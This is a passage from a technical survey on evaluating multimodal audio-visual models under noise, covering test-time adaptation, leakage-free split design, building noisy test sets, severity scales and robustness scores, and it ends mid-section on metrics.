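*Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026) introduces FIRE, which has the highest scores in 2026 on damaged video with intact sound. FIRE freezes the trained network and inserts a small correction after each layer of each encoder. It trains these corrections to move the averages and spreads of the features towards their clean-data values. On Kinetics50 under Gaussian noise, FIRE raises accuracy from 48.2% to 59.3%, compared with 50.7% for READ. Across fifteen video corruptions, average accuracy is 60.5% for the unadapted model, 63.4% for READ and 68.6% for FIRE.

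The drawback is that someone must store those clean statistics and supply them with the model. BriMPR, the runner-up in that comparison, normally uses 32 clean samples. When Maharana, Mehra and colleagues removed these samples and ran it without resets, it scored 55.4% on Kinetics50's video corruptions, below the unadapted model's 59.7%.

*Multi-modal Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Probabilistic Gaussian Calibration* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaPGC, a method that needs no clean data. It is based on the assumption that often only one modality shifts, as when darkness affects a car's camera but not its laser scanner. For each class, AdaPGC keeps a running average and covariance of the sound, picture and fused features separately. It uses these to make a second set of predictions, identifies the less reliable modality from the disagreement between the modalities, and moves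 its features towards the other's.

The extended version in *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also handles absent inputs. If the video is missing, it estimates the fused features from the sound features $z_a$:

$$\hat{z}_F = \mu_F + \Sigma_{Fa}\Sigma_a^{-1}(z_a - \mu_a)$$

The averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ come from earlier clips in the stream that had both inputs. Unusually high energy in a sound feature, for example, shifts the estimate of every fused feature that has tended to vary with it. If the camera were dead from the first clip, the method would have no complete clips to learn from.

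## Which noise may a model meet before the final test?

Noise training and test-time adaptation both expose a model to noise before its final score. A score of 70% on a noisy split can come from a model that has never been exposed to noise or from one trained only on the same kind of noise, and these results support different claims. Most studies handle prior exposure to noise in one of four ways.

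| Training | Validation | Test | What a good noisy score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Noisy | The model copes with this noise without preparation |
| Clean | Noisy | Other noise | Settings tuned on some noises carry over to others |
| Noisy | Noisy | Other noise | Training on some noises helps with others |
| Noisy | Same noise | Same noise | The model works where its developers know the noise in advance |

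### The four arrangements in recent work

AlMarri and colleagues train on 3,954 clean videos and corrupt only the 800 test videos. Their fusion weights also depend only on clean data. However, two constants set the shape of the weighting curve, and the dataset description lists no validation split for choosing them.

For each method, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, kept the settings that did best on held-out validation data from the training domains, and retrained with two more seeds. They did not use windy sound or blurred video to make any of these choices. With the same search budget for every method, the specialised methods gained little over ordinary training. On sentiment data, for example, the best of them reached 66.6% accuracy and ordinary training reached 65.6%. Keeping the corrupted data out of model selection suits someone who already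 has a classifier and wants to know how fog will affect it.

When the training data is clean and the validation data is noisy, the network never fits its parameters to noise, but noise affects choices such as when to stop training. Shen and colleagues do something close to this in an experiment on running time. They train on clean data and choose the number of adaptation steps by accuracy under noise, but they measure that accuracy on the test data.

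Kim and colleagues train on noise and test on different noise. Their "unseen" faults are new to the final training stages, but the model starts from an AV-HuBERT checkpoint that had already trained on speech with added noise. Researchers therefore need to check a model's pretrained parts too before calling it clean-trained.

Training with matched noise suits a machine that will always run on the same factory floor. Shen and colleagues use matched noise in their main comparison, but the ranking of the methods changes almost completely when they repeat it with clean training. The table shows the results on BRCA, a set of 875 breast-cancer samples with three kinds of molecular measurement. The corruption is the same mixture as on Food-101, with ε = 5 and 10% mismatched samples.

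| Accuracy on BRCA (%) | Noisy training, same noise at test | Clean training, noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| DisNCL | 68.5 | 46.5 |
| SPS | 68.1 | 46.1 |
| SMILE | 66.8 | 45.0 |
| PDF | 65.8 | 56.6 |
| QMF | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| TAHCD (their own method) | 73.2 | 67.4 |

DisNCL, SPS and SMILE learn which inputs belong together, while PDF and QMF weight the inputs by quality. DisNCL leads PDF by 2.7 points after training on noisy data but trails it by 10.1 after training on clean data. On photographs and descriptions of birds, its lead of 2.3 points likewise becomes a deficit of 10. Methods that detect mismatched pairs probably need some in their training data. The choice between DisNCL and PDF therefore depends on whether the noise will be known in advance.

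### The ImageNet-C rule and its loophole

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it. Fitting a model to those corruptions would make it look more robust than it is. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. For development, they supply four extra corruptions, one for each category in the benchmark: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens, and changed colour saturation.

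The rule excludes particular corruptions but allows similar ones, and training on a similar one can still raise the test score. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that an ordinary network trained with speckle noise, one of the four extra corruptions, reached 46.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, higher than almost all earlier methods. Three of the fifteen test corruptions are also forms of pixel noise. The paper puts a score in brackets when the training corruption is also in the test set, and it reports a separate average that leaves out the noise category.

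Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the effect of resemblance. An augmentation is a random change to a training image, such as a shift or a change of colour. The researchers combined nine simple ones into 512 training schemes and calculated how close each scheme came to each test corruption:

$$d = \min_{a} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\|$$

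Here $f(a)$ is the average shift that augmentation $a$ causes in a trained network's features, and $\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]$ is the average shift for the corruption. The formula uses only the closest augmentation, because a network needs only a few similar examples. In one test, error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the training mix.

For twelve of fifteen corruptions of small images, a shorter distance was associated with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Some resemblances are easy to miss. For example, overlaid shifted copies of a picture look like motion blur, so training on shifts lowers the error on motion blur even if no training image is blurred.

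Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions very different from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that both benchmarks would be about equally hard for an ordinary network.

| Test error (%) | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
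| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of Gaussian noise to the training images, cuts the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on a new benchmark of dissimilar corruptions. It matches AugMix on ImageNet-C but falls behind AutoAugment on the new benchmark. Five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop in performance on the new benchmark, so its corruptions are not simply harder.

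DeepAugment with AugMix still cuts the error by 9.4 points on the new set, so part of the progress was real. But the result depends on which ten corruptions the set contains. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues conclude that the corruption types should be treated as a small dataset and split into validation and test sets, with validation types that are dissimilar to the test types. They consider the four official extra corruptions too similar to the test corruptions to use for validation, and the speckle-noise result supports this view.

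Multimodal studies have followed this advice only in part. Shen and colleagues report results on matched and unseen noise separately, and Wei and colleagues tested a noise estimator on salt noise after it was trained on Gaussian noise. Kim and colleagues' new faults resemble their training faults, and computing a distance such as $d$ between new and training faults would have identified the similar pairs before the test.

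### How test information leaks

Leakage happens when information about the test data reaches the model or its developers before the final score. Noise recordings can cause it. AVROBUSTBENCH has only five recordings for frost, for example, so a model trained on those five could learn the recordings themselves. Cutting each recording into pieces and splitting the pieces between training and test does not solve this, because a fan, for example, hums the same way throughout a recording. Kim and colleagues divide their noise recordings into training, validation and test sets. Some of their background noise is other people talking, and none of those speakers is in both the training and the evaluation data.

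Noisy copies create a similar problem, so if a clean clip is in the test set, its blurred copy cannot be in the validation set. ImageNet-C has a related weakness because it consists of corrupted ImageNet validation images, and developers often tune their models on the clean versions.

Pretraining can expose a model to some of the inputs that a later experiment treats as missing. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) gives the example of IMDer, a method for incomplete data. According to the instructions in its public code, users should start from a model trained on complete data and then fine-tune it on the same dataset with inputs removed. Rheude and colleagues avoid this exposure by deciding which inputs are missing before any training starts.

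Choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) by its score on the noisy test split lets the test labels influence which model is reported. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the test set has 519 pairs, like MVSA's. Each measured score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the highest of ten independent scores would average about 63%. Checkpoints from one training run share many mistakes, so the real overestimate is smaller, but the published gain on MVSA's noisiest setting between 2023 and 2025 was only about 2.5 points.

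Test-time adaptation may use the test clips, but using their labels to choose its settings is leakage. Shen and colleagues measured test accuracy after every five adaptation steps and reported the running time at the number of steps with the best accuracy, which was 5 on clean data, 20 under mild noise and 30 under strong noise. A system in use has neither labels nor a given noise level, so it could not choose the number of steps this way.

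The choice of step count probably does little harm to the accuracy figures, since accuracy levels off at around 30 steps on all four datasets. The running time is more doubtful, because it was 99 milliseconds with the 5 steps chosen for clean data and 165 with the 30 chosen for strong noise. Choosing one step count on separate validation data and using it for every condition would give a fair figure.

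### The CREMA-D case

The official repository for CREMA-D, a dataset of 7,442 clips, provides no standard split. Its only guidance is that the same person should not appear on both sides of a split.

AUG, a 2025 training method that uses a boosting algorithm, uses the data split of an older method, OGM. That split has no validation data, so the model was selected on the test set. Some speakers also appear in both the training and test data, which makes the test easier because the network has already learned, for example, how those actors look and sound when angry. In the original publication, AUG outperformed a wide range of multimodal methods.

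Rheude and colleagues retested AUG with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the clips into five groups, with no actor in more than one, and used each group once as the test data. They tuned every method in the same way. Their plain baseline passes one feature vector per modality through a transformer.

| Method | Accuracy on clean CREMA-D (%) |
|---|---|
| Picture alone | 31.9 |
| Sound alone | 60.8 |
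| PDF | 59.8 |
| AUG | 61.1 |
| Plain baseline | 67.2 |

The standard deviation across the five groups is about three points for each method. AUG still improves the predictions from video alone, but its fused score is no better than sound alone and is now six points below the plain baseline. PDF is also level with sound alone. Rheude and colleagues tried AUG with its original output layer, with another optimiser and with a search over all its settings, and the ranking stayed the same.

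Because the reimplementation could still be at fault, the researchers also ran the official code for two other methods, DGL and ARL, and changed only the evaluation. They split the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, with no speaker in more than one set, and chose checkpoints on the validation set. DGL fell from 77.5% to 67.3% and ARL from 76.6% to 65.9%, which puts both about level with the plain baseline.

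The experiment corrects both faults at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. A rough calculation suggests that selection on the test data contributed less. If the original test set held a tenth of the clips, a score near 67% would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The best of a hundred equally good and independent checkpoints would then score about four points above their average by chance, well short of the ten-point drop. Shared speakers probably account for much of the rest, and training on fewer clips may have contributed too.

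These are clean scores, but a noisy copy of a leaky test set still shares the same speakers with the training set. Different splits may be one reason why papers on noise report such different late-fusion baselines on clean CREMA-D. Rheude and colleagues suggest that researchers who need continuity report two scores, one on the inherited split and one on a corrected split.

### Clean, noisy or mixed validation data

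None of these studies trained the same models and compared the three ways of choosing among them, so the evidence is indirect.

Clean validation data are the natural choice for a claim about models that were not prepared for noise, and the model that does best on them is sometimes also the best on corrupted data. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that image networks with similar clean error mostly had similar errors under corruption. In Dong and colleagues' test on HAC, the method with the best clean score was also the best under blur.

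There are large exceptions, though. Two of the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, VGG-19 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-121, have clean errors of 25.8% and 25.6%, but their mean corruption errors are 81.6 and 73.4. This measure expresses a model's errors on corrupted data as a percentage of an older network's. A clean validation set would give little basis for choosing between the two. It would also give little basis for choosing how much training data to corrupt in Kim and colleagues' work, where that choice mattered in heavy noise but hardly at all on clean sound.

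Noisy validation data reveal such differences, but they favour methods that suit the types of noise in the validation set. A developer who validated on the ImageNet-C corruptions would have judged Patch Gaussian as good as AugMix, but its error rate is 4.2 points higher than AugMix's on dissimilar corruptions. Validating only on noisy data can also harm clean performance, since the best number of adaptation steps in Shen and colleagues' experiment was six times as high under strong noise as on clean data.

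A single split can contain both clean and noisy images. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a version of ImageNet with Gaussian noise on 10% of the training images and on 50% of the validation and test images. The network scored 51.1% on the validation images and 48.9% on the test images. On the noisy images alone it scored 45.5% and 43.0%, which implies about 57% and 55% on the clean ones. The overall scores don't show this gap of more than eleven points between clean and noisy images.

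A mixed score also depends on the share $q$ of noisy samples:

$$S = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{noisy}}$$

Suppose model X scores 66% on clean clips and 40% on noisy ones, and model Y scores 62% and 50%. Y has the higher average when the share of noisy clips, $q$, is above 0.29. A developer using a half-noisy validation set would therefore select Y, but if the camera is foggy on one day in ten, X will make fewer errors. For a device that will encounter noise, the best of the three options is a mixed validation set with separate scores for clean and noisy clips. The developer can then weight the two scores by a realistic $q$ and check whether the choice of model depends on it.

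### A worked allocation

Take an invented dataset of 100 actors with 75 video clips each, for a classifier of emotions that uses sound and picture.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 60 | 20 others | 20 others |
| Clips | 4,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Familiar picture faults | Gaussian noise, defocus blur | The same types | The same types |
| New picture faults | None | Objects over the mouth | Frozen frames, fog |
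| Familiar sound faults | White noise, 60 music recordings | White noise, 20 other music recordings | White noise, 20 other music recordings |
| New sound faults | None | 20 wind recordings | 20 babble recordings, random silences |

The developer first divides the actors among the splits and keeps every clip, along with its corrupted copies, in the same split as its actor. The developer also assigns whole music recordings to splits before cutting them. The voices in the babble belong to people who appear nowhere else in the data. Gaussian and white noise are generated, not recorded, so each split gets new random draws.

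The corruption types are divided by family. Shot noise and speckle noise belong with Gaussian noise, and motion blur and pixelation with defocus blur, so none of them can count as new in the test. Objects over the mouth cannot count as new either, because the developer has already used them to choose settings. Sorting by eye can miss a resemblance, so a distance like that of Mintun and colleagues is worth calculating for the image faults.

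Each candidate setting then gets three validation scores, and the developer writes down the selection rule in advance. For example, the developer could pick the setting with the highest plain average of the three scores, excluding any setting whose clean score is more than one point below the best.

| Setting (invented scores, %) | Clean | Familiar faults | New faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
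| A | 66.0 | 55.0 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| B | 65.5 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 55.2 |
| C | 63.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 |

C has the highest average but loses three points on clean clips, so the rule selects B. The developer chooses any test-time adaptation settings on the same validation data, freezes everything, and runs the test once. The test gives a clean score, a score on familiar faults and a score on new ones, which should stay separate because they measure different things.

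The same allocation can serve all four arrangements. A second model, trained on only the clean copies of the 4,500 clips and selected on clean validation clips, shows how well a model performs on noisy clips when neither training nor selection included any. Selecting that model on the noisy validation clips instead shows how much tuning on noise helps a model trained only on clean clips.

With only twenty test actors and a handful of fault families, a different draw could change the ranking. Rotating the actors through five groups, as Rheude and colleagues do, reduces the dependence on which actors are drawn. To reduce the dependence on the fault families, the developer can repeat the experiment with the families exchanged, moving fog to validation and objects over the mouth to the test. Each repetition needs its own training and choice of settings, and the developer has to fix the list of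 exchanges before seeing the first test score.

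## How should the noisy test split be built?

The developer first decides which clips and fault types belong in the test, then generates the noisy files. Small choices in the second step, such as when the software draws its random numbers, can change a score by as much as some of the gains that papers report for new fusion methods.

### Same clips, untouched originals

Clean and noisy scores should come from one list of clip identifiers, because the two splits can end up with different clips when a dataset consists of web links. Chen and colleagues chose 15,450 test clips for VGGSound, but dead links had reduced them to 14,046 by the time Maharana and colleagues made their noisy copies. A clean score from an older paper therefore covers clips that the noisy copy lacks. Suppose a classifier labels 65.5% of the surviving clips correctly and would label 55% of the lost ones correctly. Its clean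 score on the full set would be 64.5%, and measuring the accuracy loss from that score would understate it by one point.

The program that adds the noise also decodes each file, often resizes it, and saves it again. These steps can lower accuracy on their own, so the developer should run the clean clips through the whole program with the noise strength at zero and compare accuracy with that on the originals. Any drop comes from the processing. Lossless formats, such as PNG for frames and WAV for sound, avoid most of the problem, while JPEG would discard some of the added noise.

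### Draw the noise once

Stafylakis, Khan and Tzimiropoulos (2018), in *Pushing the boundaries of audiovisual word recognition using Residual Networks and LSTMs*, fixed their test noise in advance. Their networks use sound and lip movements to identify which of 500 words someone speaks in a 1.16-second clip from BBC television. During training, the researchers drew new background noise at random and combined up to three recordings at once. For the test, they made one noisy copy of all 25,000 clips at each of seven signal-to-noise ratios, from −10 to 20 dB in steps of 5, adding a single noise recording to each clip. Every network was therefore tested on the same noisy clips.

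Drawing new noise for each model would add chance variation to the comparison. Suppose a model gets each of 100 uncertain pairs in MVSA's 519-pair test set right on half of all noise draws. Its score would then have a standard deviation of about 1 point across draws. The difference between two models with separate draws would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.5-point gain published on MVSA's noisiest setting since 2023. With 14,046 clips and the same proportion of uncertain ones, the standard deviation of a single model's score would be only 0.2 points.

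Fixed noise makes the comparison between models fair, but the result then depends on one random draw. For a small test set, the developer can save three or more complete noisy copies, score every model on all of them, and report how much each model's scores vary across copies.

Saving the noisy files is safer than saving only a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, because the same seed can produce different noise after a library update or when the software loads the clips in another order. A developer who has to rely on seeds should calculate a separate one for each clip from the clip's identifier and the name of the fault, but not the severity. The five copies of a laughing-baby clip, one for each severity level, then contain the same stretch of the same vacuum-cleaner recording at different volumes.

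Each set of files also needs a note of the noise's units and of the preprocessing step at which the program added it.

### Test every combination of faults

In a factorial design, the tester lists the settings for each factor and scores each combination, called a cell, separately. A small design for the laughter clips might look like this.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Damaged input | Neither, sound, picture, both |
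| Type | Vacuum cleaner or babble for the sound, blur or Gaussian noise for the picture |
| Severity | Five levels |
| Duration | Whole clip, one two-second block, two seconds in scattered pieces |

Each input can be clean or have one of 30 faults (two types, five severities and three durations). Letting sound and picture vary independently gives 31 × 31 = 961 combinations. Requiring the same severity and duration when both inputs are faulty reduces this to 121, but leaves out cases such as faint hiss with heavy blur. Adding a few mismatched combinations, such as level 1 on one input and level 5 on the other, would cover the extremes.

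Some inputs cannot fail separately. Many systems that judge a speaker's mood get their text from a speech recogniser, so a noisy microphone damages the transcript as well. *OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit for making noisy videos of people talking, which can run a speech recogniser on the damaged sound so that recognition errors appear in the text. A cell with noisy sound and a perfect transcript represents a system whose text comes from another source, such as human-made subtitles.

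### Report cells before averages

Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, report each model's score for every combination of working sensors before averaging. They tested models that label each pixel of a simulated street scene using a colour camera, a depth sensor, a laser scanner and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. They replaced the data from failed sensors with zeros and scored all fifteen combinations with at least one working sensor. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, so higher is better. The last two rows are calculated from each model's fifteen scores.

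| Working sensors | StitchFusion | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| All but the event camera | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| All but the laser scanner | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| All but the colour camera | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| All but the depth sensor | 33.7 | 42.8 |
| Plain average of the fifteen | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Average if each sensor fails 10% of the time | 63.3 | 62.7 |

Unlike an average, the cells show that neither model gains anything from the event camera or the laser scanner and that both depend heavily on depth.

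The two averages also disagree about which model is better. The plain average treats a car with one working sensor as being as common as a car with four. The other assumes that each of $n$ sensors fails independently with probability $p$, so a particular combination with $k$ failures has the weight

$$p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

MAGIC leads by three points on the unweighted average, but StitchFusion leads by 0.6 points when failures are rare. Readers who know how often their own sensors fail can calculate the weighted average that applies to them only if the paper reports the score for each test condition.

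Liao and colleagues leave out the case in which every sensor fails, which in effect gives it a score of zero. That case has a weight of only 0.0001 with four sensors and $p = 0.1$, but it would be a quarter of the total with two inputs and $p = 0.5$. When the faults are noise, a clip with both inputs damaged still gets a prediction, so the average should include that case with its own score.

### What does "50% of modalities corrupted" mean?

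The shared protocol for noise-robust fusion corrupts "50% of modalities" instead of testing each combination of clean and damaged modalities separately. On VGGSound, CAV-MAE scores 65.5% with clean inputs, 56.0% with the picture damaged, 50.5% with the sound damaged and 35.5% with both damaged, so the result depends on how "50% of modalities" is interpreted. If the software assigns the damage at random, each interpretation gives a weighted average of these four scores.

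| What the software does | Clean | Picture only | Sound only | Both | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for each input | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 51.9 |
| Damages exactly one input per clip | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 53.3 |
| Damages both inputs in half the clips | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50.5 |
| Flips coins, and flips again if both inputs would suffer | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 57.3 |
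| Damages the sound of every clip | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50.5 |
| Damages the picture of every clip | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 56.0 |

The same model on the same noise can therefore score anywhere from 50.5% to 57.3%. In the first three rows, half of the pictures and half of the soundtracks are damaged, and the only difference is how often the two faults coincide. If both occur together in a share $b$ of the clips, the accuracy is

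$$53.3 - 5.5\,b$$

where $b$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The 5.5 is the extra loss from joint damage. On Kinetics-Sounds it is 10.2, so the same choice could move the score by up to 5.1 points.

The fourth row follows a rule from *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for missing inputs. It distinguishes two quantities that other papers often confuse. The missing rate is the share of all inputs in the dataset that are absent, and the missing probability is the chance that each input of a given sample is absent. Because the benchmark always keeps at least one input per sample, a missing probability of 50% removes only 43% of the inputs with its three modalities, and a third with two.

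AlMarri and colleagues vary the share of damaged test videos in seven steps from 0% to 100%. They measure average precision, which depends on how clean and damaged videos rank against each other, so the mixture can matter. For plain accuracy, the intermediate steps add no information, because the expected score changes linearly from the clean value to the fully noisy one. If a classifier is scored by accuracy, the developer should damage every clip in the noisy split, and readers can calculate the expected score for any mixture from the clean and noisy results.

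### Choosing the severity levels

A useful noise scale starts where the noise has a measurable effect and ends before it removes all the information a model could use. AVROBUSTBENCH's top level is too severe for some models. At that level of Gaussian noise, Wav2CLIP labels 0.56% of VGGSound clips correctly, barely above chance. Heavier noise could hardly lower that score, and comparing Wav2CLIP with another failing model would mean little.

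Without added noise, the sound-only network of Stafylakis and colleagues mislabels 345 of the 25,000 test clips, so adding lip movements can improve its accuracy by at most 1.38 percentage points.

A noise scale that is too low is harder to notice, because the model appears robust. In *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents*, Zhang, Xu and Fu (2025) predict the paths of people and vehicles outside a camera's view from noisy position signals. They added several types of noise at strengths from 0 to 0.1. One of their error measures rose only from 12.70876 with no added noise to 12.70878 with the strongest Gaussian noise. When each sensor got a different type of noise, the errors at all five strengths were identical to the last printed digit.

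A small change in score on the noisy split may mean the model is robust, but it could also mean that the noise was tiny compared with the signal or never reached the model. To rule this out, a tester can raise the noise strength until the score falls and check that the numbers entering the network have changed.

Each level should also do more damage than the one before. Yi, Shi and colleagues checked this on ten fixed pairs of video frames, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, the change in the difference between neighbouring frames, and SSIM (structural similarity), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. With five levels and three measures, each fault gets twelve comparisons between adjacent levels. Damage increased in all twelve for the four scales they designed themselves, and in nine to twelve for most of the twenty they took from earlier benchmarks.

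Colour saturation is one of the borrowed scales. Its five levels multiply the strength of the colours by 0.1, 0.3, 2, 5 and 20. Level 2 is milder than level 1, which leaves the picture almost grey.

The spacing of severity levels also matters. For compressed sound, Maharana and colleagues store each frequency component with 24, 16, 8, 4 or 2 bits at severity levels 1 to 5. A CD uses 16 bits per sample, so the sound is practically intact at levels 1 and 2, and most of the damage comes at the last two levels. This fits the results for TBN, their older kitchen-action model, which loses much of its accuracy on this corruption only beyond level 3.

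Matching different faults by image quality doesn't make them equally hard for a model. Yi, Shi and colleagues found that motion-tracking programs did worse on darkened frames than on brightened ones, even though the darkened frames were closer to the originals by peak signal-to-noise ratio. They also compared three faults on their driving scenes with the same faults in RobustSpring, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. The structural similarity (SSIM) values were nearly equal, but the programs' outputs shifted 2.0 to 6.4 times as much on the driving scenes. The datasets and the trained models also differed, so the scenes alone may not explain the gap.

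Alternatively, the developer could set the levels by finding, for each fault, the strengths at which a reference model keeps 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% of its clean accuracy on the validation clips. Level 3 blur would then be as hard as level 3 hiss for that model, and its scores would avoid both extremes. However, this method hides which fault does the most harm at realistic strengths, so the developer should list the physical settings beside the levels. The reference model should not be one of the competitors.

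### Can people still recognise the clip?

The noisy copy keeps the clean clip's label, which is fair only if the copy still contains the evidence for that label. Maharana and colleagues' volunteers scored 89% at the highest severity, which suggests that the level is reasonable overall. But the test used only 30 clips, an average of two for each corruption, and the volunteers saw only corrupted versions, so we don't know how many errors they would have made on the originals.

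The volunteers reported relying on the sound in some clips and the picture in others, so a correct answer doesn't show that both inputs were still recognisable.

A stronger check would use randomly chosen clips from each cell, with some people judging the clean version and others the noisy one. Nobody should judge both versions of the same clip, since remembering the first would help with the second. Other groups could judge only the sound or only the picture. The volunteers in the original study needed 20 to 30 seconds per clip. At that rate, twenty clips for each of fifteen corruptions at three severities, with three people per clip, would take about 19 hours in total.

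If people recognise the clean clips but not the noisy ones, the developer should lower the noise strength or present the cell as a test of missing modalities. The test is working as intended when models fail on clips that people still recognise, as with AVROBUSTBENCH's compression, which left the pictures clear and the sound audible. Reviewers can also catch clips where the noise has added a second correct label.

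### Noise that was there already

Stafylakis and colleagues describe their untouched television recordings as speech without additive noise, which is a more accurate name than "clean".

Noise already in a recording changes the effect of adding more at a given level. Suppose the laughter in a web clip has a power of 1 and the room noise behind it a power of 0.1, a true signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The software that adds noise can't separate the two, so it treats the total of 1.1 as the signal. Noise added at a nominal 20 dB has a power of 0.011 and lowers the true ratio from 10.0 to 9.5 dB, a barely audible change. On a studio recording with a silent background, the same setting lowers the ratio to 20 dB from a much higher value. At a nominal 0 dB, the two clips end up within a decibel of each other. Mild levels are therefore a weaker test on web data than their labels suggest, while the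 harshest levels produce roughly the same true ratio on both kinds of recording.

Many web photographs also have existing damage, such as compression blocks, blur or watermarks. Deleting these samples would make the split easier and break the comparison with earlier results. It is better to keep them, have people tag a few hundred random samples as damaged or undamaged, and report scores for the two groups separately.

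### The cost of the full set

AVROBUSTBENCH applies fifteen corruptions at five severities, which gives 75 variants of each test set. VGGSound's test set has 14,046 ten-second clips, so its variants total about 2,900 hours of video.

Testing damage to each input alone and to both together needs no extra files, because the developer can save the damaged soundtracks and pictures separately and pair them with each other or with the clean versions during the test. Scoring then takes 75 × 3 + 1 = 226 passes through the test set, or about 3.2 million classifications. For a model like CAV-MAE, whose encoders work separately, the software can run each encoder once on each clean or damaged copy, save the features and repeat only the final layers.

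The storage needed depends on the stage at which the developer saves the files. An uncompressed 224 × 224 frame takes about 0.15 megabytes, so the frames in 75 copies of the test set take about 1.6 terabytes. Frames saved at that size suit only networks that take 224-pixel input, and larger frames take more space.

Dropping severity levels 2 and 4 reduces the 226 passes to 136. This is usually better than dropping clips, because VGGSound has only about 45 remaining test clips per class. The developer should choose the reduced set of cells before seeing any test scores.

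### Ready-made generators and released files

Several projects supply code for making noisy copies, so a developer need not write every fault from scratch.

| Generator | Made for | Faults | How the user sets severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVNA, by Yuan and colleagues | Videos of people talking | Sound, picture and transcript, each set separately | A number for each fault, plus its start and end |
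| AVROBUSTBENCH, by Maharana and colleagues | Recognising events and actions | Fifteen linked pairs of sound and picture faults | One of five levels, shared by both inputs |
| RobustA, by AlMarri and colleagues | Detecting violence and other abnormal events | Eight for the picture, eight for the sound | The share of damaged videos |
| The benchmark by Yi, Shi and colleagues | Tracking motion between frames | Twenty-four, picture only | One of five levels, with published settings |

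OpenVNA gives the most control over how long the noise lasts. A few lines of code can blur or blank 80% of a clip at an intensity of 0.5 and add an echo to the whole soundtrack at an intensity of 0.3. It can also erase features directly, either at scattered moments or in one continuous stretch. Yuan and colleagues built it partly because MultiBench corrupts only extracted features and Robust-MSA, another tool for noisy speech videos, mainly demonstrates the effects on single clips.

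OpenVNA's random mode chooses from the user's list of faults. This suits training data, but for a test split the developer should save the chosen settings along with the finished files. An intensity of 0.5 has no physical unit, so a paper that uses it also has to give the blur radius or noise amplitude. None of the four includes frozen frames among its faults, so the developer would have to add them.

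Publishing the corrupted files is the surest way to give every laboratory the same test. AlMarri and colleagues promise to release their corrupted videos and the features they extracted from them. The features save time, but anyone testing a different encoder needs the videos.

If copyright prevents the release of web clips, the developer can publish the noise recordings with a list of each clip's identifier, noise file, starting point and volume factor. A checksum for each finished file, which is a short code that changes if the contents do, lets another laboratory confirm that it has rebuilt the same file.

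The prediction for every clip in every cell is also worth releasing. Maharana and colleagues' appendix lists identical VGGSound scores for CAV-MAE and EquiAV under all fifteen corruptions, but another table in the same paper lists different scores for CAV-MAE. Readers could use the individual predictions to determine which scores are correct.

### Checklist

1. List the clip identifiers and use the same list for every clean and noisy score.
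2. Score a copy that has been through the whole program with the noise set to zero.
3. Save the noisy files in a lossless format, or give each clip its own seed.
4. Make several noisy copies if the test set has only a few hundred samples.
5. Write down the units, the preprocessing step, and the type, strength and duration of each fault.
6. Score clean inputs, each damaged input alone, and both damaged together.
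7. Damage every clip in a noisy cell, and state the weights behind any average.
8. Check that accuracy falls from level to level and stays clear of guessing.
9. Ask people to label random clips from each cell, with clean clips for comparison.
10. Tag a sample of the clean split for noise that was there already.
11. Fix the list of cells before the first test score.
12. Release the files, or the means to rebuild them, with checksums and predictions.

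## Which scores and statistical tests report robustness fairly?

A noisy test split gives each model a grid of accuracies. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, noisy accuracy is the share of the $n$ test clips that the model labels correctly:

$$A_{c,s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Fifteen corruptions at five severities give 75 scores per model, which papers usually reduce to one or two. The choice of summary can determine which model ranks first.

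### Absolute and relative robustness

Maharana and colleagues report two scores based on the drop from clean accuracy $A_{cl}$, with both accuracies in per cent:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{A_{cl} - A_{c,s}}{100} \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{A_{cl} - A_{c,s}}{A_{cl}} = \frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{cl}}$$

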